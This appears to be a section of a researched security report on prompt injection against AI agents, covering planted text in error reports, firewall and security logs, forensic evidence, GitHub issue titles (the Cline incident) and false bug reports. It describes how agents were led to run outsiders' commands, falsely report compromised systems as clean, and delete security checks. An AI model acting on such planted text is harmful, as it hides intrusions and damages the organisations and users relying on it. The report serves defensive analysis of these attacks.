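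Seer repeated the repair in its own answer, which hid where the repair came from. A coding agent might discount advice in a stranger's error message, but it has less reason to discount a conclusion from Sentry's AI. A person who saw both systems recommend the same repair might also take this as confirmation, although both got it from the outsider. Labelling or removing outsiders' text when the coding agent receives it would fail because the text is by then part of Seer's answer, so the defence has to act before Seer reads the report.

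### What the attacks have in common

Each platform has to accept text from strangers to work. Sentry and Datadog need reports from browsers they do not control, and a firewall log would be of little use without the blocked requests. The Cloudflare attack did not even need a key, because the attacker only had to send a request that the firewall would block.

In each case the agent also got the text through a genuine connection to a service that the organisation had chosen. That connection showed only that the text came from the service, but the agent acted as though the service had also verified the content. Sentry, for example, had never checked whether the error had happened or whether the suggested repair was sound.

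The agent could then act on what it had read without a separate check. Tenet argues that the same combination exists elsewhere, for example where an agent reads Datadog and controls Kubernetes. This is plausible, since Kubernetes can restart or replace a company's running services.

A person started each of these investigations, so remediation was only partly automated. The outsider had to plant the text and wait for someone to ask about it, but a busy team might make such requests every day, for example to fix open errors or review blocked traffic. Once the agent had started, it needed no further authorisation to run the commands, according to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*. If an alert started the agent automatically, as can happen with AWS's agent, the outsider would not have to wait for a request.

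### Laboratory results, real targets and criminal use

Only the June tests reached agents in use at outside organisations. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* describes all the reported August attacks as controlled laboratory tests.

| Attack | Setting | Reported result | Possible targets found online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, June | Agents at real organisations | 85% success, more than 100 agents | 2,388 organisations with usable keys |
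| Cloudflare, August | Laboratory | 9 of 10 trials with Claude Code | At least 48 organisations |
| Datadog, August | Laboratory | Worked on Claude Code | More than 2,700 keys |
| Sentry's Seer to Cursor, August | Laboratory | Worked on Cursor | Nearly 2,400 keys |

It is not entirely clear what the organisations in the June tests had agreed to. Propelex, a vendor's blog, describes them as consenting. Tenet Security refers only to controlled testing, and reports that agents ran its code at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Consent matters for interpreting the results as well as for the ethics of the tests, because developers who knew about the test may have asked their agents to look at Sentry when they otherwise would not have.

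Some coverage greatly overstated the August findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by calling half of Fortune 500 companies vulnerable. This claim appears to come from the shares that use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%), but a company is vulnerable only if it also connects an agent that can read the logs and make changes. Tenet's scan found 48 organisations with a Cloudflare setup that might be susceptible, six of them confirmed members of the Fortune 500.

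No outside group appears to have repeated either set of tests. The closest independent support comes from Shah's planted logs and from Choi and colleagues, who studied discussions on GitHub. Coding agents there use an author's name and role to judge whether to follow a comment. Choi and colleagues wrote a single comment that the agents could read as two, the second apparently from one of the project's maintainers. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI could all run the outsider's commands as a result. This confirms that widely used coding agents can mistake a stranger's text for trusted advice, but it doesn't confirm that they do so 85% of the time.

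As of early December 2026, no primary source appears to support reports that criminals have used Agentjacking. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Agentjacking Exploits Sentry Logs to Hijack Claude Code, Cursor, and Codex* describes an "active exploit campaign" that continued until 21 June, but its evidence is Tenet's research, which reports Tenet's own tests. The misunderstanding may come from Tenet's statement that agents can be hijacked "in the wild", a phrase that security researchers normally use for real attacks. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a victim would see an authorised agent running a command and might never connect it to an error report.

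### Could the platforms fix the problem?

Tenet reported the June attack to Sentry on 3 June. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix the root cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text, which The Next Web argues treats the symptom and not the cause. According to Hyrax (2026), another vendor's blog, Sentry also said that model providers run middleware, the software between a model and its tools, where a defence could be added.

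Sentry is right that it can't solve the problem by screening reports as they arrive. Anyone can copy the key a browser uses to send reports, and real crash reports contain all kinds of text, so neither the key nor the wording shows whether an error happened. A filter for known phrases fails once an attacker rewords them. Sentry also can't see what a customer's agent does with a report.

The argument is weaker for the step in between. Sentry provides the connector through which agents read its reports, so it can distinguish the sender's text from its own. The June attack relied on making the two look the same. The connector could put them in separate fields and strip the formatting from the sender's text. It could also remove the sender's text, as AIOpsShield does with text from outsiders, but a developer fixing a bug often needs the exact error message.

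Separate fields could make the attack harder but probably would not prevent it. The GitHub tools that Choi and colleagues studied already returned comments in a structured format with the author's name in its own field, and the models still misread an outsider's text as a new comment. A false diagnosis might also persuade an agent because it is plausible, even if it is clearly labelled. Sentry has more control over Seer, because it runs Seer and decides what Seer reads. It could, for example, stop Seer from recommending commands whose only source is the text of a report.

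Customers can also reduce the risk. Sentry assigns a key to each project, and programs on a company's own servers can read that key from a private setting. A company could therefore keep server errors in a separate project, whose key never appears on a website, and connect its agents only to that project. This would keep out reports from strangers, although genuine server errors might still include text that a visitor typed.

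Sternberg partly agrees with Sentry. He told TechSpective that responsibility should be shared, as cloud companies and their customers eventually learned to share it. In his view, Anthropic can't secure every session by itself either, because it doesn't know enough about each business to tell a legitimate software installation from a malicious one.

Tenet reported the August findings to Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare in June. According to SC Media, Tenet said that "everything was reported, and where fixable, fixed before this talk", and that the platforms acknowledge they can't close the underlying weakness at their end. This is Tenet's summary of the platforms' position, and it doesn't specify what Datadog or Cloudflare changed.

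Anthropic fixed a separate flaw that Tenet reported in the Claude Desktop app. A hostile document could get data past the app's network restrictions when a user asked Claude to analyse it. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw without issuing a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. The fix does not address false reports in Sentry or false findings in a firewall log.

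Tenet advises blocking agents' outgoing network connections by default and having a person approve every command, and it has released a free tool that does both for Claude Code and Cursor. Blocking connections would stop the attacks on Sentry and Datadog users as Tenet demonstrated them, because both required a download. It might not stop the Cloudflare attack, in which the agent changed the domain records through a connection the company had approved. Tenet also recommends software that monitors agents and stops harmful actions, which is similar to what it sells.

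#### Google's fix for Gemini Cloud Assist

Google had dealt with a milder version of the problem in 2025. Tenable's *The Trifecta* describes three flaws in Google's Gemini AI. One was in Gemini Cloud Assist, which helps customers manage their systems on Google's cloud and can summarise their logs. An outsider could send a request that left instructions in a company's log. If a user then asked Cloud Assist to explain the log entry, its summary could include a link to a fraudulent page.

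Tenable, a security company, reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google confirmed it two weeks later. Google removed clickable links from Cloud Assist's log summaries. Outsiders could still put text in the logs and Gemini could still read it, but the text could no longer produce a disguised link.

Google could make this change alone because it controlled both the assistant and the screen that displayed the summary. Sentry has no such control over a coding agent. The attack Tenable described also needed a person to act on the summary, typically by clicking the link, whereas a coding agent can run a command without showing anyone a link. Google's fix is narrow even for Cloud Assist, because a summary could still repeat a false diagnosis in plain words and an engineer might act on it.

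## AI security analysts that read attackers' text in logs

In the Cloudflare demonstration, a false log entry led an agent to change a company's domain records. A security team's AI assistant can also do harm by failing to act. If text in a log leads it to classify a real attack as harmless, the intruder gains time and the staff may never learn of it.

### What AI analysts do

Staff in a security operations centre (SOC) spend much of their day reading logs and alerts from many systems and deciding which ones matter. AI assistants label alerts as harmless or malicious, summarise incidents and recommend responses. Some can also start containment, which limits what an intruder can reach. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a study of simulated attacks, a language-model defender monitors logs and network traffic and can block connections, stop suspicious programs, replace passwords and keys, or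 disconnect a computer.

Labelling often determines whether anyone does the other jobs, though it may look like the least risky of them. *The Weight of Evidence*, Wilson's poster from Microsoft at DEF CON 34 in 2026, describes agents that increasingly help decide which alerts to close and which to escalate. Once an assistant closes an alert, a person may never look at it.

The intruder writes much of the evidence for that decision, since the untrusted fields in a security log often come from the attack itself. Text planted on a web page reaches an AI assistant only if the assistant opens the page, but a security log is designed to record attacks, so a single request can carry both the attack and the text meant to hide it.

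### Which log text misleads a model

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang tested four kinds of text that an attacker could put in a log:

- A direct override tells the model to ignore its instructions.
- A persona hijack claims to come from someone in authority, such as the SOC's administrator.
- Context manipulation imitates the layout of the log or an analyst's verdict, so that the case seems already decided.
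- An obfuscated payload makes an instruction look like encoded data.

They generated artificial logs of common attacks, such as password guessing and attempts to slip database commands into a web form. Each test used 120 malicious entries and 80 harmless ones, and every malicious entry had the planted text in one field that an outsider controls. A single model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response. The planted text succeeded if the model called a malicious entry harmless, omitted or played down the attack in a summary, or advised against action.

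The model ran with either a bare prompt or one of three defences. The first marked the boundaries of each field and warned the model that the contents were untrusted data. The second added a filter that replaced suspicious phrases. The third kept the marked fields but, instead of filtering, restricted the model's output to a fixed form, such as one of three labels or one of three prewritten recommendations.

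Obfuscated payloads never worked. Direct overrides never worked in labelling either, and succeeded at most 15% of the time in the other tasks. The other two classes did much better:

| Task | Planted text | Bare prompt | Marked fields | Filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Labelling | Context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
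| Summary | Persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Recommendation | Persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Recommendation | Context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

The two failed classes serve as a rough control. When malicious entries carried those texts, the model never labelled one harmless, so it could recognise the attacks when no persuasive text accompanied them. The failures also lower the paper's overall averages, which are 26.6% for the bare prompt and 11.8% for fixed answers. An adversary would presumably use the two classes that work, for which the averages are 50.5% and 23.5%. The filter's average for those two classes is 22.5%, about the same as for fixed answers.

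Fixed answers raised the success rate of persona hijacks in labelling from 15% with marked fields alone to 33%. They restrict what the model can write only after it has read the false claim of authority. Pandey and Bhujang think this claim tips more decisions towards "harmless" when the model has few options.

Summaries were the easiest to corrupt because the model has to choose what to mention. By the researchers' count, none of the summaries behind the 96% figure explicitly labelled the entry "benign". They omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, so software that searches summaries for a false label would miss them. The count may not be fully accurate, though, because the one corrupted summary printed in the paper does call the entry benign.

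These rates come from a small, older model reading artificial logs, and they may not transfer to current assistants. Such figures go out of date quickly. For example, Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a simple program to imitate an AI analyst, using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would fool the bare-prompt labeller 92% of the time, but the real model resisted all of them.

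### A false address in a Windows log

Attackers can also use log text to mislead investigators about where activity came from. In 2025, LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* described three tests by a consultant at SpiderLabs, the security company's research team. (A SIEM is a central system for collecting and analysing security logs.) The consultant planted text in logs from a web server, a remote-login service and Windows, then asked language models to summarise the logs. Each summary gave a false source address instead of the true one.

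The Windows summary also gave the wrong computer name, making a failed login appear to come from a payroll workstation. It included a recommendation that staff investigate the false address. An analyst who followed it could spend hours on an uninvolved machine while the real attack continued elsewhere.

The Windows test did not require a valid account, but the log fields had to be long enough to hold the text. The consultant had read that usernames were limited to 20 characters, but Windows recorded 120 characters in each of the username and domain fields. LevelBlue at first withheld the vendor's name, then disclosed in 2026 that it was Microsoft. Microsoft's security response centre had decided that the issue did not meet its threshold for immediate servicing.

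That decision has some justification. The finding concerns the Windows event log, not one of Microsoft's AI assistants, and the log accurately recorded what the client sent. A strict length limit would leave less room for planted text, but it would also discard evidence and would not protect web server logs, where the browser description has no maximum length. LevelBlue does not name the models or give success rates, so its tests show that the attack can work but not how often.

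### Agents that investigate a compromised computer

Forensic agents examine a computer after a suspected break-in, when the intruder may already control it. Nakajima (*The Dark Side of Autonomy*, Black Hat Asia 2026) connected such an agent to Velociraptor, a tool for collecting evidence from many computers. A simulated intruder controlled one Windows machine and left text where the agent would look, for example in the settings of a scheduled task (a program that runs at set times).

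Nakajima showed that the agent could report that it had found no threat, or accuse a harmless program and invent reasons. Nakajima also showed that it could use Velociraptor to run the intruder's software, spread to a second machine and send data out.

Only the first outcome has published success rates. Nakajima ran four models 50 times with each of four analyst requests, which ranged from a detailed procedure with a fixed answer format to a casual question.

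| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual question | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The attack's success depended heavily on the analyst's request. With the same planted text, Qwen3 hid the evidence in every trial of two requests and in none of the 50 trials with the fixed format. Those 50 trials can't rule out a true success rate of almost 6% (at 95% confidence), but the difference between the requests is far too large to be chance.

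The fixed format worked much better here than in the tests by Pandey and Bhujang, possibly because it required the agent to list notable tasks and give reasons. That is harder to do without examining the evidence than choosing a label. The request also set out the investigation step by step, so the format may not be the only cause. The planted text asked for a reply that did not fit the format, so an attacker who expected the format might do better.

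Limiting the agent's permissions stopped only some of the attacks. Velociraptor has an investigator role that can collect evidence but can't run arbitrary programs, and Nakajima found that this role blocked the attacks that took over the agent's tools. It did not prevent the agent from hiding evidence or accusing the wrong program, because the agent needs no special permission to write a false report.

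Nakajima also recommends that a person use a checklist to review whether each response follows the required format, contains suspicious commands or strays from the expected scope. A false statement that the computer is clean could pass all three checks, so the reviewer would have to look at some of the original evidence to find the mistake.

*Poisoning the SOC*, a second DEF CON poster, tests conditions closer to real use. Seymour, of Salesforce, traced which outsider-controlled fields make it through a company's production log system, and tested whether text in them could steer the agents that read the logs. The abstract lists suppressed detections, decoy investigations, tool calls chosen by the attacker, and denial of analysis, in which the agent reaches no conclusion. It gives no success rates. Denial of analysis may be nearly as useful to an intruder as a false "harmless" label, since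 either can delay the response.

### Defenders trained by reinforcement learning

Some experimental defensive agents learn from the rewards and penalties that follow their actions. They do not read prose, so a false explanation in a log would not mislead them. According to *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, organisations were still not using such agents in practice as of 2024.

At each step, the defender receives an observation o, such as the number of file transfers and failed logins on each computer, and has to infer from it where the intruder is. In *Ask the Expert* (2026), for example, the defender receives only partial and delayed observations from alerts and network telemetry. The defender's policy, the rule it has learned, assigns a probability π(a | o) to each possible action a.

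An intruder who can change what the defender observes can therefore change what it does. For example, if the defender has learned to leave a computer alone when its transfers look like those of ordinary staff, it will probably do nothing about an intruder who steals files at the pace staff normally share them. If the defender is still learning, such observations can also change its policy, because it may learn to associate a compromised computer with normal use.

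Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), in *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense*, define the intruder's aim as finding an observation ô that maximizes the expected value of Σ γᵗ r̂ₜ when the defender follows the policy π(a | ô). Here r̂ₜ is the intruder's reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The intruder first works out which observation would produce the most useful response from the defender, and then which actions on the network would produce that observation.

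Their experiment used a simpler deception on a network of ten computers. The defender could isolate a computer or move it to a decoy network, and lost reward if it did either to a computer behaving normally. Against an undisguised intruder, the best version of the defender learned to let the theft happen in the decoy network, where the stolen file was fake. When the intruder added actions that ordinary users also perform, it stole the protected file most of the time and the defender failed to learn a suitable policy.

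The published deception result covers one learning algorithm on one small network, and some versions of the defender performed badly even without deception. But other defenders probably share the weakness, because researchers generally train them against predictable, logical attackers, as Meijer notes in *The Art of Digital Deception* (2024). This training gives the defenders little experience of being deceived.

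Other researchers have changed the defender's observations directly. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks* (2023) represents the state of a network as 80 zeros and ones, and describes an attack that inserts false alarms and missed detections into this data before the defender sees it. The aim was to train defenders to cope with such errors. Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley argue in *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) that such tampering is unrealistic in network defence, because encryption and similar methods can protect logs and traffic. However, an intruder can still create misleading activity that the monitoring system records accurately.

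All of this requires more access than planting text in a public website's log. The intruder in *Ask the Expert* starts with control of one user's computer. Molina-Markham and colleagues assume the intruder can gain high privileges on the computers it compromises, but not on the equipment that manages the network. In *Steerability of Autonomous Cyber-Defense Agents by Meta-Attackers*, a work in progress, Burbano, Sasahara and Cardenas (2025) analyse an attacker who has partly compromised the defence agent itself. They want to identify the components that would give such an attacker the most influence, so that defenders can protect those first.

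The intruder is assumed to be already inside, so these attacks are not a way of breaking in. They still matter because the defender's main job is to contain someone who has already broken in.

### Separating the provider's fields from the client's

AIOpsShield protects operations agents by replacing outsiders' text with labels. A security assistant can't discard that text so freely, because it is sometimes the only sign of an attack. For instance, an attempt to inject commands into a database may be visible only in the data the visitor submitted. A less drastic safeguard keeps all the text but bases automated decisions only on fields the provider generated.

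Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, apply part of this idea to an AI agent that investigates visits to a decoy, a storage area on Amazon's cloud that no legitimate user has a reason to open. They divide each log record as follows:

| Source of the field | Fields |
|---|---|
| Provider | Time, source address, access key identifier, account identity, storage area, operation, error code |
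| Client | Name of the requested file, client software's description of itself |

Before the language model starts investigating, ordinary software groups records into one incident if they share a source address, access key, account identity and storage area and follow one another within 15 minutes. An intruder can't use a misleading file name to move a record into a different incident, because the provider generates all the fields used for grouping.

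Manivannan and Alharthi also say that software should shorten the client's text, encode its special characters and mark it as data before the model reads it. Their prototype does none of this, and they did not test it against planted text, so the case for the full safeguard rests on reasoning rather than a measured success rate. The preprint is unfinished, with placeholders where the models' names should be.

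The division would have stopped LevelBlue's false address if the software had copied the address from the original field into the summary without letting the model rewrite it. It could also protect containment. For example, a rule might block an address after 50 failed logins in five minutes. The server supplies the address, the times and the count, so nothing an intruder types as a username can prevent the block. A model could still read the usernames and describe them to an analyst, as long as its description could not cancel the block.

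Decisions to do nothing need the same protection. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model cite the specific fields behind any "harmless" verdict and never advise inaction without explicit evidence that software can check. If each field were also labeled with who supplied it, the software could reject a verdict that relied on the client's description of itself. More alerts would then reach people, so the assistant would save less time.

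Fields from the provider can still mislead, because they record what the intruder chose to do. If someone uses a stolen key, the provider will correctly log the victim's account, and an automatic response may lock out the victim. Manivannan and Alharthi's system fully reconstructed nine of their ten simulated intrusions, but it split the other into two incidents because of a 20-minute pause. Under the same grouping rule, an intruder's switch to a new address or key would also start a new incident. The safeguard limits the influence of false text, but a defender still has to consider whether someone staged the events.

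### Attempts outside laboratories

The clearest sign that attackers have tried to mislead AI analysts is a malicious program that the security company Check Point described in 2025. According to Nakajima, it contained text telling an AI to disregard its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The presence of this text doesn't show that the attack worked. The text was aimed at AI that examines a program's code, not at an assistant reading a SOC's logs. It was also a direct override, the class of attack that never succeeded against GPT-4o mini when the model labelled log entries.

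Nakajima also cites a report from Sygnia, another security company, in which text made an AI summary for SOC staff leave out signs of a well-known hacking tool. This was a demonstration, not a criminal case.

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to describe a criminal using log text to hide an intrusion from a SOC's AI. Such cases would be hard to notice, because nobody follows up the alert when the attack succeeds. However, a false summary leaves the original log unchanged, so an organisation that keeps its logs can search old entries for planted text and check what its AI concluded at the time.

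## False bug reports, the Cline incident and automated code repair

Bug reports and failed tests can trigger repairs to a program's code, much as alerts trigger repairs to a running system. On some projects, an AI agent sorts and replies to each new bug report, and on others an agent also writes a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. Both bug reports and failed tests can contain text that an outsider typed.

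Researchers staged most of the attacks on operations agents and security assistants. But in February 2026, an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, to its real users. The attack probably began with the title of a bug report.

### The Cline incident

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an AI agent to save maintainers work by answering issues (bug reports) on GitHub, which hosts the project's code. Each new issue started a workflow (an automated task on GitHub's computers) in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 examined the issue and responded. The workflow put the issue's title directly into the model's instructions.

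A security researcher noticed the danger within days. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how a bug report title worded as a technical requirement could lead the agent to install and run an outsider's program. Khan tested this on a copy of the project, and the agent ran the program every time.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan sent two more emails and a message to Cline's chief executive but received only a ticket number, so Khan published the finding on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the company removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens, the secret keys that let a program release new versions.

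The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working tokens for Cline. Khan passed this on. Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old tokens and had found no unauthorised releases up to 9 February.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used one of the old tokens to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Cline released a clean version at 11:23, marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30 and revoked the token. The unauthorised version had been current for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, puts downloads at about 4,000.

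That is roughly the usual number of Cline downloads in eight hours. One of the reports collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* puts downloads at around 90,000 a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. Automated systems, rather than people, would have made some of these downloads.

#### What the release did

Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without asking the user. Cline reports that the incident never affected its extensions for the VS Code and JetBrains editors, which have far more users.

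Cline calls the addition benign. Likhith disagrees, because OpenClaw runs continuously in the background, can execute commands and has access to the whole disk. Likhith also points to a critical flaw in OpenClaw, but that flaw affected versions from before the end of January, and the unauthorised release fetched the latest version. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. The impact was low mainly because of what the publisher chose to add. With the same token, the publisher could have delivered a program that stole passwords from every machine that installed it.

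### How the attacker probably obtained the token

Khan considers the AI agent the most obvious way in, but not a proven one. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have used the agent to get the token, and reports that a third party did use the token.

The best evidence is a deleted issue that Bargury recovered by using an AI tool to search public archives of GitHub activity (*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, 2026). An account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation service had opened the issue on Cline's project on 28 January. The issue's title closely followed one that Khan had used in testing. About five minutes later, the account closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

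This happened 12 days before Khan published the finding. Khan had tested the flaw on a copy of the project that was public at the time, and Bargury thinks the attacker found it by watching Khan's activity on GitHub.

Several of Cline's nightly releases failed in an unusual way between 31 January and 3 February. Khan recognised the failures as typical of a tool that Khan had written and published to demonstrate this kind of attack.

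Someone tried the attack on the real project, signs of tampering appeared in the release process within days, and a stolen token turned up two weeks later. This sequence makes the agent the likely route for the theft, but no public record shows the token leaving Cline's systems or ties the account from January to the release in February.

Bargury believes the account belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in hope of a reward. The same account had just probed a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters, and the release contained no malware. The explanation is plausible, but installing software on thousands of strangers' machines goes well beyond an ordinary demonstration.

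Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the attacker as exploiting the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. That can't be quite right, because Cline removed the agent on the day of the disclosure. If the attacker got the token through the agent, they took it before the removal and waited to use it.

### How an issue title could lead to a release

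Cline's configuration let anyone with a GitHub account start the agent. This made sense for a service meant to answer the public, but it also meant the agent acted on strangers' text that nobody had checked.

The more serious mistake was probably giving the agent more tools than it needed. It could run any command on its host computer, edit files and browse the web, but sorting bug reports required only reading the issue and the code and posting a reply. Khan recommends limiting such an agent to roughly those abilities. A misleading title could then still have caused a wrong label or an odd reply, but it could not have made the agent run an outsider's program.

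Cline had also limited the agent's GitHub permissions so that it could read the code and write to issues but not change the code, and the agent's workflow had no publishing tokens. But that workflow shared a cache with the one that published Cline's nightly test versions. GitHub keeps files in this cache so that workflows do not have to download them each time. Any workflow on a project's main branch can write to the cache, even if it was never set up to use it.

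An attacker who controlled the triage workflow could therefore replace stored files and wait for the nightly release to load them. The attacker's code would then run in a workflow that held the tokens. According to Khan, a change to GitHub's rules for clearing the cache in November 2025 had made replacing the files much faster.

Someone with the tokens for Cline's nightly releases could also publish main releases, even though the main release workflow did not load files from the cache and required a maintainer to approve each release. On npm, Cline published nightly and main versions under the same package name, so one token worked for both. The two stores that carry Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, not for a single product, so those tokens also worked for both. The maintainer's approval was a step in Cline's own workflow, and someone with the npm token could bypass it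 by publishing to npm directly.

The malicious issue appeared 27 days after Khan's first report. If Cline had switched off the agent during that time, the attack recorded on 28 January would have failed.

### Why the token still worked

On 9 February, Cline successfully replaced its tokens for the two extension stores. For npm, it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but that page did not list the exposed token.

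No adversary created this false signal, but it led Cline to stop too early. Trying the exposed token to see whether npm rejected it would have been a more direct check. The anonymous email of 10 February had also warned that the tokens still worked. Cline later told Khan that it should have investigated the warning more carefully instead of treating the replacement as complete.

StepSecurity, the security company that published Likhith's analysis, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. GitHub's automation had published the earlier releases, but a user account had published this one by hand. The release also lacked provenance, a signed record that links a package to its source code and the system that built it. Neither clue depended on the package's contents. But npm accepted the release because the token was valid, and the warning did not remove it.

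GitHub, which runs npm, had been urging developers to stop using long-lived tokens. Its *Strengthening npm security* (2025) recommends trusted publishing, in which the build service supplies a temporary credential for a single job, so there is no permanent token to steal.

The accounts conflict on when Cline adopted trusted publishing. Khan found a stored npm token in the nightly workflow, while Likhith reports that all earlier legitimate releases used trusted publishing. Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), describes the switch as a change made after the incident. Cline may have switched some of its publishing before 17 February. If so, the switch did not help, because npm still accepted the old token.

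### What Cline changed

Cline removed the AI workflows that handled issues and proposed code changes. It stopped using the cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, and replaced those credentials. After the unauthorised release, it revoked the correct npm token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* also lists the move to trusted publishing among Cline's responses. Cline promised to answer security reports promptly and to give any future triage agent stricter limits.

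The change to the cache does the most to block this route, because it would still work even if another agent ran a stranger's program. Trusted publishing would have prevented the attacker from keeping a token for two weeks and then using it. It would not necessarily stop code already running inside the release job, because that code could try to publish while the job's temporary credential is valid.

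### Bug reports that ask for harmful patches

Cline's agent was supposed to sort reports, and the attack made it do something else. An agent that repairs code is easier to misuse in one respect, because its job is to change code and an outsider can describe a harmful change as a repair.

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) tested an automated repair agent with 51 false bug reports. They sent the reports to private copies of five widely used Python projects, including Django, a framework for building websites. They used SWE-agent, which led a standard ranking of such systems when the study began in May 2025, and ran it on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. It produced a patch for every report, and 46 of the patches (90%) did what the researchers intended.

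Thirteen of the reports were meant only to waste computing time and reviewers' attention, such as one that asked for a file containing the digits of pi written out in English. The other 38 were meant to create a security weakness, and 33 of them (87%) succeeded.

In one example, the report claimed that a recent security fix in Django rejected legitimate web pages with very long tags. It named the fix, acknowledged its purpose and requested its removal. The report passed two filters, the agent deleted the security check, and neither tool that examined the patch stopped it. GitHub's Copilot, an AI reviewer, described the deleted code as "now-unused".

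The report worked much like the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry, but it did not always have to be as persuasive. Przymus and colleagues found that even a vague request to undo recent changes, with almost no reason given, led the agent to write a patch.

A small open model that can run on a home computer wrote the false reports, using the project's code and history as background. Each report cost about $0.0003 to generate and an average of $0.87 for the repair agent to process. An adversary can therefore send thousands of reports for the price of one attempted repair. Cost matters less when the aim is to plant a weakness in the code, since a single successful report may be enough.

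### Filters before repair and reviewers after it

The researchers tried several filters that read a report before the repair agent sees it. Meta's LlamaGuard, which looks for harmful intent, caught none of the 51 reports. The two versions of Meta's PromptGuard together caught three, and IBM's Granite Guardian caught five. OpenAI's o4-mini, given a short instruction to look for anything suspicious, did best, catching 24, or 47%.

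CodeQL, a tool that scans code for known kinds of weakness, flagged none of the patches after the repair. Copilot made at least one security-related comment on 30 of them (59%).

| Aim of the report | Reports | Patch did what was intended | Flagged by o4-mini before repair | Security comment from Copilot after repair | Patch failed the project's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated task | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
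| Wasted effort | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attack on the testing system | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| New weakness in the code | 14 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Removal of a security fix | 14 | 13 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 51 | 46 | 24 | 30 | 12 |

Copilot's 59% overstates the protection it gives. It displayed only one security comment with high confidence. On 17 patches it made low-confidence security comments, which a reviewer must click to see. A comment also doesn't block a patch, so a person would have to read it, understand it and reject the change.

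Together, o4-mini and Copilot would have stopped 35 of the 51 attacks, assuming someone acted on every security comment. All the filters combined with Copilot would have stopped 37 and let 14 through.

Stricter filters also reject more genuine reports. When the researchers ran o4-mini on 100 real issues from one of the projects, it wrongly flagged three. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini flagged 34. If a project received 1,000 reports and ten were malicious, o4-mini would catch about five of the ten at these rates and also flag about 30 genuine ones, so most of its warnings would be false. Przymus and colleagues recommend making o4-mini answer in a fixed format. This cut the number of genuine reports it flagged to one, which may have been rightly flagged, but it also reduced the number of attacks it caught from 24 to 18.

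People might be better than the filters at catching false reports. A software developer and a security specialist who examined the reports found them plausible at first glance, but thought a person would stop most of them after a closer look. Some asked for code that sends private settings to an outside server, which should alarm any experienced developer. Requests to remove a security fix were harder to judge. But the two reviewers were studying the reports for an experiment, and a maintainer with dozens of open issues may not read each one as closely.

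The study covers one repair agent and a model from May 2025, so the 90% figure may not hold for current systems. Its bug reports were also fairly crude compared with what a determined adversary might write, because the researchers did not revise them after seeing which ones the filters caught.

### Why passing tests does not show that a patch is safe

Most repair agents run the project's tests on a patch before proposing it. In the experiment, 35 of the 51 patches caused no new test failures. Another four caused some, but no more than the project tolerates to allow for tests that fail unpredictably. The remaining 12 failed. Of the 38 patches that aimed at a security weakness, 27 would have passed.

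A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. Passing the tests shows only that the program behaves correctly on the inputs they use. To be safe, the program must not cause harm on any input that outsiders can send. The tests cover a tiny fraction of those inputs, and an adversary can search the rest for one that does damage.

Suppose a website rejects names longer than 200 letters because extremely long ones can stall the server. Its tests use 20 ordinary names, the longest with 40 letters. A patch that removes the limit passes all the tests because none of them uses a name long enough to reach it. Someone then submits a name of ten million letters, and the site stops responding.

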